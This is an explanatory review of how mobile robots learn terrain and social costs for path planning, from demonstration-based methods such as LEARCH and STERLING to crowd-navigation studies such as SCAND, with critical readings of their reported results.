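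None of the local planner's short motions could match a human's path exactly, so for the third version Silver and colleagues first learned costs with the global planner. They used these costs to find the available motion that crossed the best ground while still making progress, and treated that motion as the example to learn from. The resulting system drove faster, backed up less and drew less current than the engineered one, with a similar rate of safety stops. Three years of hand tuning had left little room to improve performance, so the main benefit was that the learned system took less human effort.

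### Cleaning up demonstrations

Human driving contains errors that can distort the learned costs. Suppose a driver heads straight for the goal, sees that the way ahead is a dead end and turns back. LEARCH treats each moment of a drive as an example of what to plan with the information available at that moment. The driver therefore appears to have planned to turn back before the dead end was visible, which no sensible cost function can explain.

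To find such moments, Silver and colleagues first fitted a cost function to a single drive, using a more flexible model than they planned to use in the end. They then measured how badly each moment violated the requirement that the demonstrated path have the lowest cost, and removed the outliers. If even an overly flexible model couldn't fit a moment, the problem was probably in the example. In one test, the filter removed about 10% of a drive. The fit to the remaining 90% improved, and the match with drives not used in training improved slightly.

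The filter can also remove correct behaviour. If a driver steers around newly sown grass that the sensors can't distinguish from bare soil, the swerve looks as inconsistent as a mistake. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that an expert examine the rejected moments, which may reveal something the robot needs to be able to detect.

Other errors affect a whole drive. People often take a slightly longer path than necessary across uniform ground, for example by passing a large obstacle on the longer side. No positive cost for that ground can make the longer path the lowest-cost option, so the algorithm keeps lowering the cost towards zero. Silver and colleagues solved this by giving equal total weight to the labels that raise costs and the labels that lower them. This made no meaningful difference with simulated demonstrations, which were perfect by design, but clearly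 improved the results with human ones.

To allow for small wobbles in a person's driving, the algorithm replaces the demonstrated path with the lowest-cost path inside a narrow corridor around it. In one example, where two of the demonstrated paths passed slightly too close to trees, using the corridor tripled the learned cost of trees on average. Narrow corridors improved the match with new drives, but wide ones erased useful information, since a driver may have a good reason to keep 2 m away from something.

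### From Crusher to TravSUITE

Researchers now have far more driving data to learn from. Viswanath and colleagues trained their long-range map on 1,130 km of GPS tracks from 299 areas, and a Warthog robot using their planner travelled distances within 5.5% of a human baseline. But GPS tracks don't include data from the vehicle's own sensors, which a robot needs to steer around nearby objects.

TravSUITE, Triest and Shaban's off-road system, learns from about four hours of driving in a full-size all-terrain vehicle with lidar and a camera. The drives covered two sites and all four seasons. A single neural network receives a map built from the sensor readings so far and predicts a completed map of the ground around the vehicle, along with a cost and a maximum speed for each cell.

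Inpainting completes the map by predicting the shape and appearance of ground that the sensors haven't seen properly. The training targets come from the same drive, since the vehicle usually gets a better view later. The speeds come mainly from how fast the driver crossed each cell. To learn the costs, Triest and Shaban combine the maximum entropy approach with a procedure like LEARCH. They take a 50 m stretch of driving, plan a path to its end using the current costs, and adjust the network according to the difference in how often the two paths visit each cell. Nobody has to label terrain, but the method assumes that the driver chose well.

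Triest and Shaban removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. They compared planned paths with the driver's using a modified Hausdorff distance, which averages the gaps between paths instead of taking the largest. With the same number of demonstrations, inpainting reduced the distance from 1.77 to 1.39 on unseen parts of the main site and from 1.54 to 1.40 at the second site. Inpainting only the shape of the ground gave 1.41 and 1.44, so most of the benefit came from geometry. Using only the latest sensor reading instead of an accumulated map raised the distances to 1.51 and 1.45.

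A much smaller network scored 1.52 and 1.50 without inpainting, better than the full-size network without it. Triest and Shaban conclude that a large network is hard to train from demonstrated paths alone. A path shows which way a person went but little about how to interpret a camera image, and the inpainting task provides that missing information.

The ablations give less support to the idea that the cost function must be a neural network. Triest and Shaban also tested a hand-designed formula from an earlier system, TerrainNet, applying it to the inpainted map and using IRL only to tune its coefficients. Its distance was 1.46 at the main site, slightly worse than TravSUITE's, and 1.40 at the second site, where the two were nearly equal. Another variant, which first predicted the completed map and then learned costs from it, had the lowest distances, at 1.30 and 1.38.

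In the hardware test, the vehicle drove a snowy course of about 1.4 km at the main site, with vegetation and man-made obstacles. One version of TravSUITE was more cautious about uncertain ground. The network predicts a range of possible costs for each cell, and this version used the average of the highest ones instead of the overall average. It became more cautious at high speed and less cautious when the vehicle made little progress.

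| System | Interventions | Of which collisions | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravSUITE with added caution | 1 | 0 | 4.49 |
| TravSUITE | 2 | 2 | 4.79 |
| TerrainNet formula, tuned with IRL | 1 | 1 | 5.23 |
| Small network without inpainting | 4 | 1 | 4.33 |

Triest and Shaban report 80% fewer navigation errors and 5% faster driving, but they don't name the baseline. The 80% fits a comparison between the cautious version and the small network without inpainting. Adding interventions and collisions gives five errors for the small network and one for the cautious version. However, they define collisions as a subset of interventions, so this sum counts one event twice. Interventions alone fell from four to one, or by 75%. The 5% matches the difference in top speed between the same two systems, while average speed rose by about 4%.

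The tuned TerrainNet formula had the same number of interventions and a 16% higher average speed. But the cautious version avoided a collision by driving around a set of traffic cones, which were absent from the training data, while standard TravSUITE planned a path straight through them. The results are encouraging, but so few events on a single course can't establish a reliable ranking.

The trial also did not measure how well the robot's routes matched people's wishes. The safety operator was to intervene only if a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress, so driving across a flower bed without slowing down would not have changed the intervention count.

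## How does a robot learn which ground people prefer it to cross?

A robot can avoid a flower bed only if its software recognises the flowers and gives them a high enough cost. The traditional method has two steps. First, in a step called semantic segmentation, a trained classifier assigns each part of the camera image to a class from a fixed list, such as concrete, grass or mud. Then the software looks up the cost of each class in a table that the operator has filled in.

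The table is easy to change. An operator who no longer minds the robot crossing grass can edit one number, and the next cost map will use it. But the classifier can only output classes on its list. If the list includes vegetation but not flower beds, the operator can't protect the flowers without also closing off the lawn. *Visual Representation Learning for Preference-Aware Path Planning* (Sikand, Rabiee and colleagues, 2021) describes two more problems. Some ground is a mixture, such as grassy dirt, and people have to label more images by hand for every new class.

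*OVerSeeC* (2026) describes a system that builds cost maps from satellite images using terrain names and preferences that the operator writes in ordinary language, so the list of terrain types is not fixed in advance. A series of earlier projects at the University of Texas at Austin tried to do without terrain names altogether.

### Learning terrain from unlabelled driving

These projects replace the list of classes with a learned representation, a short string of numbers for each small patch of ground. After training, the difference between two patches' numbers reflects how different their ground is. A mixture can then have numbers between those of its ingredients, and a new kind of ground can get its own.

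Sikand and colleagues' system, VRL-PAP, learns both the representation and the costs from recordings of a person driving the robot. It converts the camera images into an overhead view and cuts out patches about the size of the robot. It then collects them in threes:

- an anchor, which shows a spot that the person went on to drive over
- a similar patch, which shows the same spot from a different position
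- a dissimilar patch, which shows a spot on a shorter route that the person could have taken but didn't

A neural network converts each patch into six numbers. The distance between two patches is the distance between their sets of numbers, and training reduces

max(distance from anchor to similar patch − distance from anchor to dissimilar patch + margin, 0)

This penalty is zero when the dissimilar patch is farther from the anchor than the similar patch by at least the margin. A second network converts the six numbers into a cost. It is trained to give avoided patches a higher cost than driven ones, again by a fixed margin.

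In the courtyard, a driver who takes the 14 m detour provides anchors on the pavement and dissimilar patches in the flower bed. Like LEARCH, VRL-PAP learns by comparing the driver's route with a shorter one, but it doesn't need an engineer to design the features. It assumes that the driver rejected the shorter route because of the ground. If the driver chose the longer route for the view, the robot would learn to avoid pavement that is fine to cross.

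Sikand and colleagues tested VRL-PAP in 2021 on a Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot, along four routes with sidewalks, dirt, grass and shrubs. VRL-PAP needed no interventions. Depending on the route, a segmentation system from the US Army Research Laboratory averaged between 2 and 4 interventions per run, a purely geometric planner between 4 and 7, and a geometric planner with a hand-annotated map of desirable paths between 0 and 1. VRL-PAP had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on other drives in the same place, while the segmentation system had trained on a public dataset that lacked the site's short shrubs and smooth dirt.

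The researchers then tested both VRL-PAP and the segmentation system in a place with gravel that the robot was supposed to avoid. Both drove onto it. After retraining with three more demonstrations, totalling 47 seconds of driving, VRL-PAP kept off the gravel. It also completed a 440 m loop in a park without an intervention.

### STERLING: learn the terrain first, ask later

VRL-PAP needs a driver whose route shows what they want to avoid. In *STERLING* (Karnan, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the robot instead uses any kind of driving to learn to distinguish terrains, and a person ranks the terrains afterwards.

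A robot's camera can't see the ground under the robot, so STERLING takes up to 20 earlier images of each spot the robot crosses, all from within 2 m. It cuts out the half-metre square showing the spot in each image and pairs these patches with up to two seconds of readings from the robot's motion sensors, joints and feet at that spot. It converts the readings into frequencies, which capture the kind of shaking rather than its exact timing.

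One network then converts the image patches into numbers, and another does the same for the physical readings. Training makes the numbers for two views of the same spot similar to each other and to the numbers for the readings from that spot. This objective alone could be met by giving every patch the same numbers, which would be useless. Two further terms prevent that by requiring the numbers to vary between patches and to carry different information from one another.

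Next, a clustering algorithm sorts the patches into groups. The operator looks at samples from each group and ranks all the groups from best to worst. A small utility network learns to give higher scores to patches from higher-ranked groups, and the planner uses

cost = exp(−utility)

STERLING's planner, like Zhang and colleagues', compares curved arcs. It gives less weight to distant patches and combines the terrain cost with a geometric cost for obstacles and progress.

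Karnan and colleagues tested STERLING on a Spot robot at six sites on their campus, covering eight types of terrain. A trial failed if the robot didn't reach the goal or if it crossed any terrain the operator ranked below the terrains on the operator's own route. At the sixth site, they tested two sets of preferences. The operator first ranked grass below sidewalk and then ranked the two equally, with bushes last both times.

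| System | Successes at sites 1–5 (25 trials) | Site 6, grass worse than sidewalk (5 trials) | Site 6, grass equal to sidewalk (5 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STERLING | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Network trained with terrain labels | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| GANav (fixed classes with costs) | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| SE-R (terrain learned from sound and images) | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| RCA (costs from ride comfort) | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Geometric planner | 0 | 0 | 5 |

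The geometric planner had no terrain costs, so it couldn't adapt when the operator's preferences changed at site 6. Its score still rose from 0 to 5 because the operator no longer minded grass. STERLING succeeded both times with the same terrain representation, and only its utility network had to change. STERLING also matched the network trained with terrain labels without using such labels itself. However, the operator in these tests was the paper's first author, and the training data came from the same campus as the tests.

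In a longer test, Spot followed a 3-mile (4.8 km) trail beside a river. The operator had ranked dirt and cement equal first, then grass, then marble rocks. The operator had to intervene twice, not counting steering at forks and giving way to passers-by. Spot also walked around a puddle, although its training data included no puddles, but one puddle is little evidence of how it would treat other unfamiliar ground.

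### A ranking is not a price list

A ranking specifies which terrain the utility network should score higher, but not by how much. If the operator ranks pavement above flower bed, the network could learn a utility gap of 1 or 2 and match the ranking either way. With a gap of 1, the cost assigned to a metre of flower bed is 2.7 times that of a metre of pavement, and with a gap of 2 it is 7.4 times.

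But they lead to different routes. Either gap protects the flowers in the first courtyard, where the ratio has to be above 2. In the second, the ratio has to be above 6, so the robot with the smaller gap drives through the flower bed, even though it has learned the operator's ranking perfectly. Karnan and colleagues acknowledge that a ranking does not fully determine the costs, but say the approximation works well in practice.

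Their success measure only checks whether the robot crossed low-ranked ground, so a robot that took a very long detour on good ground would still pass. Setting a high penalty for bad terrain is therefore less risky in these trials than it would be for an operator who needs the robot to arrive quickly.

The ranking also doesn't determine how much weight to give terrain relative to geometry. Karnan adjusted this weight by hand for the robot trials, notes that doing so takes expertise, and suggests learning it from demonstrations instead.

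### When new ground feels familiar

STERLING needs the operator to rank every terrain the robot has met, so the robot has no ranking for a new terrain it comes across while the operator is away. Karnan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Wait, That Feels Familiar*, proposed PATERN, which estimates the rank of new-looking ground by copying that of the known ground that feels most like it.

PATERN makes two estimates of how much the operator would like a stretch of ground, one from its appearance and one from the robot's physical readings. The two usually agree on known terrain, so a large disagreement suggests that the ground looks new. The software then groups the physical readings from the new ground and finds the nearest group from known terrain. If the two groups are close enough, it gives the new ground the same rank as the known terrain and retrains the visual networks with the new images.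 For example, pebble pavement looks unlike concrete but produces similar physical readings, so it gets the same rank as concrete.

The robot can't take physical readings of ground it hasn't reached, so it still plans using the camera alone. It uses the readings only to correct what it has learned from camera images.

Karnan and colleagues trained Spot in sunshine on concrete, grass and marble rocks, ranked in that order. They then tested it on new terrain and at night. The table shows the average Hausdorff distance between the robot's route and one driven by a person, over five trials per condition.

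| Test | Before adapting | After adapting | Network trained with labels for all terrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble pavement, day | 2.31 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Same site, night | 2.29 | 1.10 | 2.74 |
| Bushes and tree shadows, day | 2.31 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Same site, night | 5.76 | 0.76 | 6.75 |

By day, PATERN performed almost as well as the fully labelled network without any new input from the operator. At night it performed much better than that network, partly because it had adapted using drives from each test site, including night drives, while the labelled network had trained only on daytime images.

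PATERN also completed a 3-mile stretch of the Ann and Roy Butler trail in Austin, in about an hour, with one terrain-related intervention. STERLING needed two on its trail run, but PATERN had received about five minutes of extra data from dirt, bushes and mulch, which are common on the trail. With one run each, the difference could easily be chance.

PATERN's inference works when the operator's reasons are physical. Someone who dislikes marble rocks because they are hard on the robot will probably dislike other ground that shakes it in the same way. The inference fails when the operator has other reasons. Suppose the operator has ranked mulch as acceptable and the robot reaches its first flower bed. The soft soil may feel like mulch, so the robot gives the bed the same rank, and retraining then teaches it to treat flowers as acceptable ground. The camera can distinguish the two, but the method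 gives feel priority over appearance. As with BADGR, the robot also has to drive over the flowers before it can learn how that ground feels.

Karnan and colleagues give protecting flower beds as one reason operators prefer some terrain to others. They say the only way to know what the operator wants is to ask, and they offer PATERN for cases where that isn't possible. PATERN can't rank ground that feels unlike any the robot has crossed before.

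### Preferences as an input

With STERLING, changing the preference ranking meant retraining the utility network, whereas an operator with a table of terrain classes only had to edit a number. Mao, Warnell and colleagues (2024) tried in *PACER* to make preferences that easy to change while also handling terrain that isn't on any list.

PACER is a neural network that takes an overhead image of the ground around the robot and three pairs of terrain patches, where the operator prefers the first patch in each pair to the second. It outputs a complete cost map. The operator can change the robot's preferences by supplying different pairs, without changing the network.

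This works only if the network learns to use the pairs. Mao and colleagues trained it in three phases. The first used about 950 campus images and one realistic ranking, from concrete through pebbles, grass and marble to bushes. The second shuffled the ranking so that the network couldn't rely on concrete always being best. The third replaced some of the terrain in the images with artificial textures and shuffled the ranking again, so that the network had to match patches to new kinds of ground.

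Mao and colleagues tested each phase by planning routes across aerial maps of the campus and measuring the share of each route that lay on the operator's most preferred ground. After the first phase, the share was 96% with the realistic ranking but only 19% when they reversed it. After all three phases, it was 77% with the realistic ranking and 70% with the reversed one. The last two phases made the network much more responsive to the operator but somewhat less accurate on the realistic ranking, which is the most common.

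On aerial maps of places outside the training data, PACER routes had 82% of their length on the most preferred ground and 10% on the least preferred, compared with 61% and 27% for STERLING. But when the three pairs showed terrain that wasn't on the map, PACER's figures worsened to 54% and 44%. The operator therefore has to know roughly which terrain the robot will encounter. Three pairs also aren't enough to fully rank many terrains.

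The team then trained each system on data from Spot and ran it on the wheeled Jackal, with five trials at each of four campus sites. PACER succeeded in 19 of the 20 trials, a classifier with fixed classes in 12, and STERLING in 6. In many of STERLING's failures, the robot clipped the edge of bad ground. STERLING assigns one cost to each patch, so a patch that is half sidewalk and half grass gets a blend of their costs. PACER assigns costs more finely, so it can follow the boundary. STERLING's perfect score a year earlier had depended partly on the robot and the sites.

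PACER assumes flat ground, so it may send the robot over a concrete curb because concrete is the preferred terrain. Mao and colleagues had not yet studied how easily ordinary users could express their preferences as pairs of patches.

### How much worse is the flower bed?

PACER had the same problem with assigning costs. Its training data spaced them evenly, so a ranking of five terrains always became 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. An operator could not express that grass was nearly as good as pebbles but bushes were far worse than either.

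In November 2025, Mao, Warnell and colleagues (2025), in *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning*, added the missing information. With their system, SPACER, the operator clicks on two pieces of terrain and also gives the strength of the preference, from 0 (no preference) to 1 (the strongest). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, turns this strength into a difference in cost:

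cost of worse terrain − cost of better terrain = ln((1 + strength) / (1 − strength))

A strength of 0.5 gives a difference of 1.1, and a strength of 0.9 gives 2.9. As the strength approaches 1, the difference grows without limit, so a second part of the training keeps the network's costs between 0 and 1.

SPACER accepts any number of pairs. It processes images with parts of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on pictures from the internet, and was trained to predict costs using artificial scenes made from 12 terrain images. On new campus drives, a version trained on real images was only slightly more accurate, with an average cost error of 0.116 instead of 0.121.

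Mao and colleagues ran their main test on seven aerial maps. On each map, they kept the ranking of terrains by true cost fixed and varied the gaps between those costs. They measured regret as how much the planned route's true cost exceeded the best route's, rather than as the ratio that Wilde and colleagues use. The other system in the comparison, CLIPSeg, finds terrain from written class names. Mao's team gave it the exact cost of every class and tried two ways of turning its output into a map.

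| System | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 | Map 5 | Map 6 | Map 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACER | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 25.5 | 16.2 | 7.5 |
| PACER | 9.6 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 71.7 |
| CLIPSeg, blend of likely classes | 12.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 33.5 | 13.3 | 302.4 | 60.2 |
| CLIPSeg, most likely class only | 9.6 | 8.1 | 1.8 | 40.7 | 71.6 | 241.3 | 63.4 |

SPACER had the lowest regret on five of the seven maps. CLIPSeg often did badly on maps 4 to 7, where the terrain looked unusual (for example, the vegetation wasn't green), even though it had the right costs. PACER beat SPACER on maps 5 and 6. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the particular environments or to chance in training, but don't test either explanation.

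Classifiers with a fixed list of terrain classes still estimate cost more accurately when the list fits the site. On 860 images from RELLIS-3D, a labelled off-road dataset, a classifier trained on that dataset had an average cost error of 0.03 to 0.04, compared with 0.10 to 0.14 for SPACER and 0.14 to 0.17 for PACER. A classifier trained on SPACER's artificial scenes had an error of about 0.3. The gap may overstate the first classifier's advantage, because Mao and colleagues found mistakes in the dataset's labels, which that classifier would have learned to reproduce.

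SPACER only partly solves the problem of setting terrain costs. The strength fixes the difference between two costs, but the choice of route also depends on their general level. With a strength of 0.5, pavement could cost 1 per metre and flower bed 2.1, and the robot would drive through the bed in the second courtyard. The same strength also allows costs of 0.2 and 1.3, which would make the robot take the 30 m detour. In the experiments, Mao and colleagues set the level by rescaling each map so that its lowest and highest costs matched the true ones. The strengths therefore mattered mainly for terrain between the best and the worst. An operator in the field would need another way to set the lowest and highest costs.

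It's also unclear what people would mean when they report a strength. Mao and colleagues describe it as both how strong a preference is and how certain the person is about it, but these can differ. A gardener may be completely certain that gravel is slightly worse than pavement. If the gardener reports that certainty as a strength of 1, the robot will make long detours to avoid a little gravel. The researchers set the strengths from known costs rather than asking users, so their study can't show how often this would happen.

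*PATH* (2026), which concerns off-road vehicles driven by remote control, requires less input from the operator. A single network learns several possible cost functions from aggressive and conservative drivers. A questionnaire then determines how much weight the higher costs get, so the same network can give bold, neutral or careful advice without retraining. This weighting reflects the operator's general attitude to risk, but it doesn't assign a separate cost to driving over flowers.

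Even exact costs per metre of ground cannot capture some preferences. For example, a gardener may mind damage to a narrow strip of flowers as much as damage to a wide bed. That is a judgement about whole routes, which are what people compare in CREStE.

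## What do people want from a robot that moves among them?

People move and react to the robot. Karnan describes social navigation as recognising what people are trying to do, adjusting the robot's path in response, and giving signals that help them adjust too. A geometric planner does none of this; it treats a person as an obstacle with a margin around it and the rest of the floor as free.

### What geometry leaves out

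A robot's map leaves out several things that people care about. Most people want a moving machine to keep some distance from them. They tend to pass each other on a particular side, which varies by country. Cutting through a queue or a conversation is rude, even when the gap is wide enough. At a narrow doorway, someone has to yield. People also want legible motion, movement that shows early on where the robot is going.

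*Learning Social Heuristics for Human-Aware Path Planning* (2025) adds a social cost for acts such as cutting a queue. Apart from some estimates that guide the search, the planner minimises

travel cost + w × social cost

As with the flower bed, the robot goes around the queue only if the weight w is high enough to justify the detour. The method also needs someone to supply the social cost beforehand.

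### Distance zones and social forces

One early source of social costs was proxemics, the anthropologist Edward Hall's theory of personal distance from the 1960s. Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026), in *RESONATE*, list its four zones:

- intimate: less than 0.45 m from the person
- personal: 0.45 to 1.2 m
- social: 1.2 to 3.6 m
- public: more than 3.6 m

Engineers can draw such zones into the cost map as an extra layer, as in *Defining Adaptive Proxemic Zones for Activity-aware Navigation* (2020). A smoother option is to surround each person with a hill of cost. The system in *G2-Nav* (2026) uses

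cost = λ₁ × goal cost + λ₂ × obstacle cost + λ₃ × social cost + penalty for impassable ground

where the social cost adds up one elliptical, bell-shaped hill per person, and the person's velocity determines the shape of the ellipse. At a point a metres ahead of the person and b metres to the side, a hill of this kind has the height

s × exp(−a² / 2σ₁² − b² / 2σ₂²)

where s is the height at the centre and σ₁ and σ₂ set the length and width. With σ₁ = 1.2 m and σ₂ = 0.6 m, a point 1.2 m in front of the person has 61% of the peak cost, and a point 1.2 m to the side has 14%. The map therefore favours passing beside a walker over cutting in front. But as Lu found, a small change in the settings of such a map can switch the robot from a wide detour to a line straight through the hill.

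Distance is only part of what makes people comfortable around a robot. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) reports experiments in which smoothness also affected pedestrians' comfort and minimum distance was not the main influence. People may not notice considerate behaviour. *Look Further* (2026) describes a study with 42 participants in a residential building, many of whom barely noticed the difference when the robot behaved in a socially aware way at a blind corner.

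The social force model, which Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published in 1995, describes how people move instead of drawing zones around them. It treats a pedestrian as if forces pulled them towards their goal and pushed them away from obstacles and other people:

acceleration = (desired velocity − current velocity) / τ + sum of the pushes

Here τ sets how quickly the person returns to their preferred speed and direction. A common choice for the strength of each push is

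A × exp(−distance / B)

where A sets the overall strength and B the range. If B is 0.5 m, the push is 2.7 times as strong at 0.5 m as at 1 m.

A controller can treat the robot as one more pedestrian and follow the forces directly. Alternatively, a planner can add up the forces along each candidate path and use the total as a cost, which Trepella and colleagues call social work. *Social Navigation for Tour-guide Robot* (2026) extends the model to account for the field of view of the person following the robot. *SNAP* (2026) argues that hand-written models like this one make assumptions that don't hold for real people, such as that everyone follows the same rule to avoid collisions.

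### The freezing robot problem

A robot in a crowd also has to predict where people will go. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem. When a scene becomes too complex, existing planners find every way forward unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

Suppose two people 2 m apart are walking towards a robot that needs a gap of 1 m. If the uncertainty about each person's sideways position grows by 0.2 m a second, the gap the planner can rely on shrinks by 0.4 m a second. After 2.5 seconds the gap is too narrow, and the planner rejects the path between them. In a dense crowd, the planner rejects every path for the same reason.

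Better forecasts would help in this example, but not if the two people were walking 0.8 m apart. A human pedestrian would still get through, because the two would make room. A planner that predicts people's paths as if the robot weren't there can't find this route, because people make room only when the robot approaches.

The remedy is to predict everyone's movements jointly. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* presents a model called interacting Gaussian processes, which assigns a probability to each combination of paths for the robot and the people around it. Combinations in which both sides give way a little are likely, so the planner can choose one of them. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) reports 488 experimental runs in a Caltech dining hall.

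Relying on cooperation is also risky, because people have to notice the robot before they can make room for it. *HiCrowd* (2026) points out that pedestrians may overlook a small robot and react too late. Researchers are still working on freezing as well. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) simulates up to 21 pedestrians in a 3 m by 3 m arena.

### Learning from pedestrians

Researchers can try to infer rules for cooperation from recordings of people walking instead of writing the rules themselves. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues applied the maximum entropy method to this problem in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They found that the social force model simulates crowds well but predicts individuals poorly, especially when people swerve to avoid each other.

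Kretzschmar and colleagues' model differs from Ziebart and colleagues' model of taxi routes mainly in assigning each probability to the paths of everyone in an encounter together, rather than to a single path. There are infinitely many continuous paths, so Kretzschmar and colleagues sample paths at random, concentrating on likely ones, to match the average features of the recordings.

Two people who meet in a corridor can pass on the left or on the right. A model that averaged the recorded paths might predict that they collide. Kretzschmar and colleagues therefore give each combination of left and right choices its own probability, and separately model how much the paths vary within each combination. The robot uses the most likely joint outcome both to predict what the people will do and to choose its own path.

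In a Turing test, judges found the model's paths more human than those of competing methods. A real robot also used the model to navigate an office. The model assumes that people act in ways that let everyone reach their destination comfortably. Kretzschmar and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable in an office but not in an evacuation.

Other researchers have varied the data and the form of the cost function. In *Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Pineau compute their features from a colour and depth camera. In *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, Fahad, Chen and Guo train a neural network on a large public set of pedestrian paths recorded in an uncontrolled setting.

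### SCAND: driving a robot considerately

Recordings of pedestrians show how people treat each other, which may differ from how they want a robot to behave. The method developed by Kretzschmar and colleagues can also learn from a person driving the robot by remote control. Karnan and colleagues collected such drives on a larger scale for the *Socially Compliant Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (2022).

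Four people drove a wheeled Jackal robot and a legged Spot robot around the University of Texas at Austin, indoors and outdoors, at busy times and near the football stadium on game days. They recorded lidar, camera images and joystick commands from 138 drives, which covered 25 miles (40 km) in 8.7 hours. The team labelled each drive with the social situations that occurred in it.

| Tag | Number |
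|---|---|
| Moving with traffic | 74 |
| Sidewalk | 57 |
| Passing groups in conversation | 38 |
| Crossing a street | 34 |
| Moving through large crowds | 27 |
| Moving against traffic | 22 |
| Stairs | 22 |
| Interacting with a vehicle | 21 |
| Narrow doorway | 15 |
| Overtaking | 14 |
| Blind corner | 6 |
| Crossing a stationary queue | 6 |

SCAND has few examples of queues and blind corners, which are among the situations that geometric planning handles worst. The data also comes from one city, where people keep to the right. A later project, CHOP, relabelled SCAND to learn from comparisons.

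Karnan used the drives to check whether considerate drivers behave alike. Given ten seconds of data from the same campus road, a neural network correctly identified which of two people was driving 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Karnan concludes that there is more than one socially acceptable way to drive. But the network also received the joystick commands, so its accuracy may partly reflect steering habits that nobody nearby would notice.

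Karnan then trained a network to copy the drivers directly, a method called behaviour cloning, and compared it with move_base, the standard planner in an earlier version of the ROS robotics framework. Fourteen people watched Spot pass them indoors, once while they stood in its way and once while they walked towards it. On a five-point scale, they gave the learned planner an average of 4.39 for social compliance and 4.71 for safety, compared with 2.86 and 2.89 for move_base.

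### How often is a standard planner enough?

Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023) obtained a result more favourable to move_base in *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*. They replayed SCAND's sensor data to four classical planners, gave each a goal 10 m ahead on the human driver's path, and measured the Hausdorff distance between the planned and human paths. They counted a plan as socially compliant if the distance was below 1 m.

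By this measure, move_base was compliant in more than 80% of scenes, although it was the only one of the four planners without social terms. According to Karnan, two planners designed for use around people scored about 75%, and move_base with higher costs near people scored 60%. All four used their default settings. In roughly 5% of scenes, the planners strayed more than 3 m from the human path. Raj and colleagues inspected 50 of these scenes and found that many required reasoning that a geometric planner can't do. In one, the robot had to approach a queue carefully and rely on people to make room.

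The 80% figure probably overstates how well move_base meets people's wishes. The goal came from the human's path, so it contained some information about where a considerate driver would go. A tolerance of 1 m is also large compared with Hall's zones. If the human driver passed someone at 1.2 m, a plan that passed at 0.3 m, inside the intimate zone, could still count as compliant. The Hausdorff distance ignores timing, so it can't show whether the robot yielded. When Karnan compared speed and steering commands instead of paths, move_base matched the human in only 60% of scenes.

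But the human path isn't the only acceptable one, so some plans that failed the test may have been fine.

### Switching between planners

Behaviour cloning came closer than move_base to the human paths on SCAND drives held out from training. But its performance fell sharply on new drives that the researchers staged in a laboratory, while move_base's stayed the same. Raj and colleagues therefore built a hybrid that uses move_base by default and the learned planner for difficult scenes.

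Each SCAND scene was labelled according to whether move_base's plan was close enough to the human path. A classifier learned to predict this label from the sensor data, and the learned planner was trained only on the scenes where move_base had failed this test. On the robot, a vote over the classifier's recent outputs determines which planner to use, which prevents rapid switching. If the robot gets too close to an obstacle, move_base takes over for a set time.

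Raj and colleagues tested the three planners on a Jackal at George Mason University and a Spot in Austin. Ten people took part in each scenario, and each encountered every planner five times. The table shows the average scores on a five-point scale.

| Robot and scenario | move_base | Behaviour cloning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackal, head-on | 2.66 | 3.63 | 4.04 |
| Jackal, intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | 4.06 |
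| Jackal, doorway | 4.08 | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Spot, head-on | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Spot, intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Spot, doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.82 |

The hybrid had the highest score in four of the six cases. Its advantage over move_base was large in three of them and negligible at the Jackal's intersection, where the classifier mostly chose move_base. Behaviour cloning often failed to reach the goal on the Jackal, or came so close to a collision that the researchers had to step in.

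Behaviour cloning also scored lower than move_base when Spot met people head-on. Karnan's result with fourteen people in a similar situation was the reverse. The two studies used different questions and different versions of the learned planner, so neither score reliably predicts how people would rate the planner elsewhere.

### Adding a social term to the map

The hybrid replaces the whole plan when it switches. Karnan also tried keeping the geometric cost map and learning only what it lacks:

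total cost = obstacle cost + goal cost + residual social cost

A neural network computes the residual from a top-down view of lidar readings. Karnan trained it on SCAND using Wulfmeier and colleagues' deep maximum entropy method. The residual ranges from −1 to 1. A positive value discourages the robot from entering an area that looks free, such as the space around a group. A negative value can draw it towards an area that human drivers favoured, but can't fully cancel an obstacle cost above 1.

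In an example with groups of people ahead of the robot, the network raised the cost around them, and the planned path went around the groups, close to the human's path. The evidence is preliminary, because Karnan shows only three scenes not used in training and reports no scores. *Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning* (2024) describes a related network that takes the positions of the people and the goal as input and also adds its output to the ordinary costs.

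Karnan's residual map is static, so it can't represent that a free spot will be occupied in two seconds. In one SCAND scene, move_base turned towards the spot a pedestrian was about to reach, and a static social cost could lead to the same mistake. The system in *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), which also uses a vision-language model to select paths, adds cost where people are likely to be over the next 2.4 seconds. It gives less weight to later positions, where the forecast is less certain.

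### Do classical planners still hold up?

Trepella and colleagues provide recent evidence in favour of classical methods. They ran eight classical controllers on a Jackal robot in a 4 m by 5 m space, with five runs in each of eight situations, and 30 participants rated the robot's behaviour. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 278 of the 320 runs. One controller succeeded in all 40 of its runs. It used the dynamic window approach, which compares possible speeds and turns over a short time, and a cost that rises near people.

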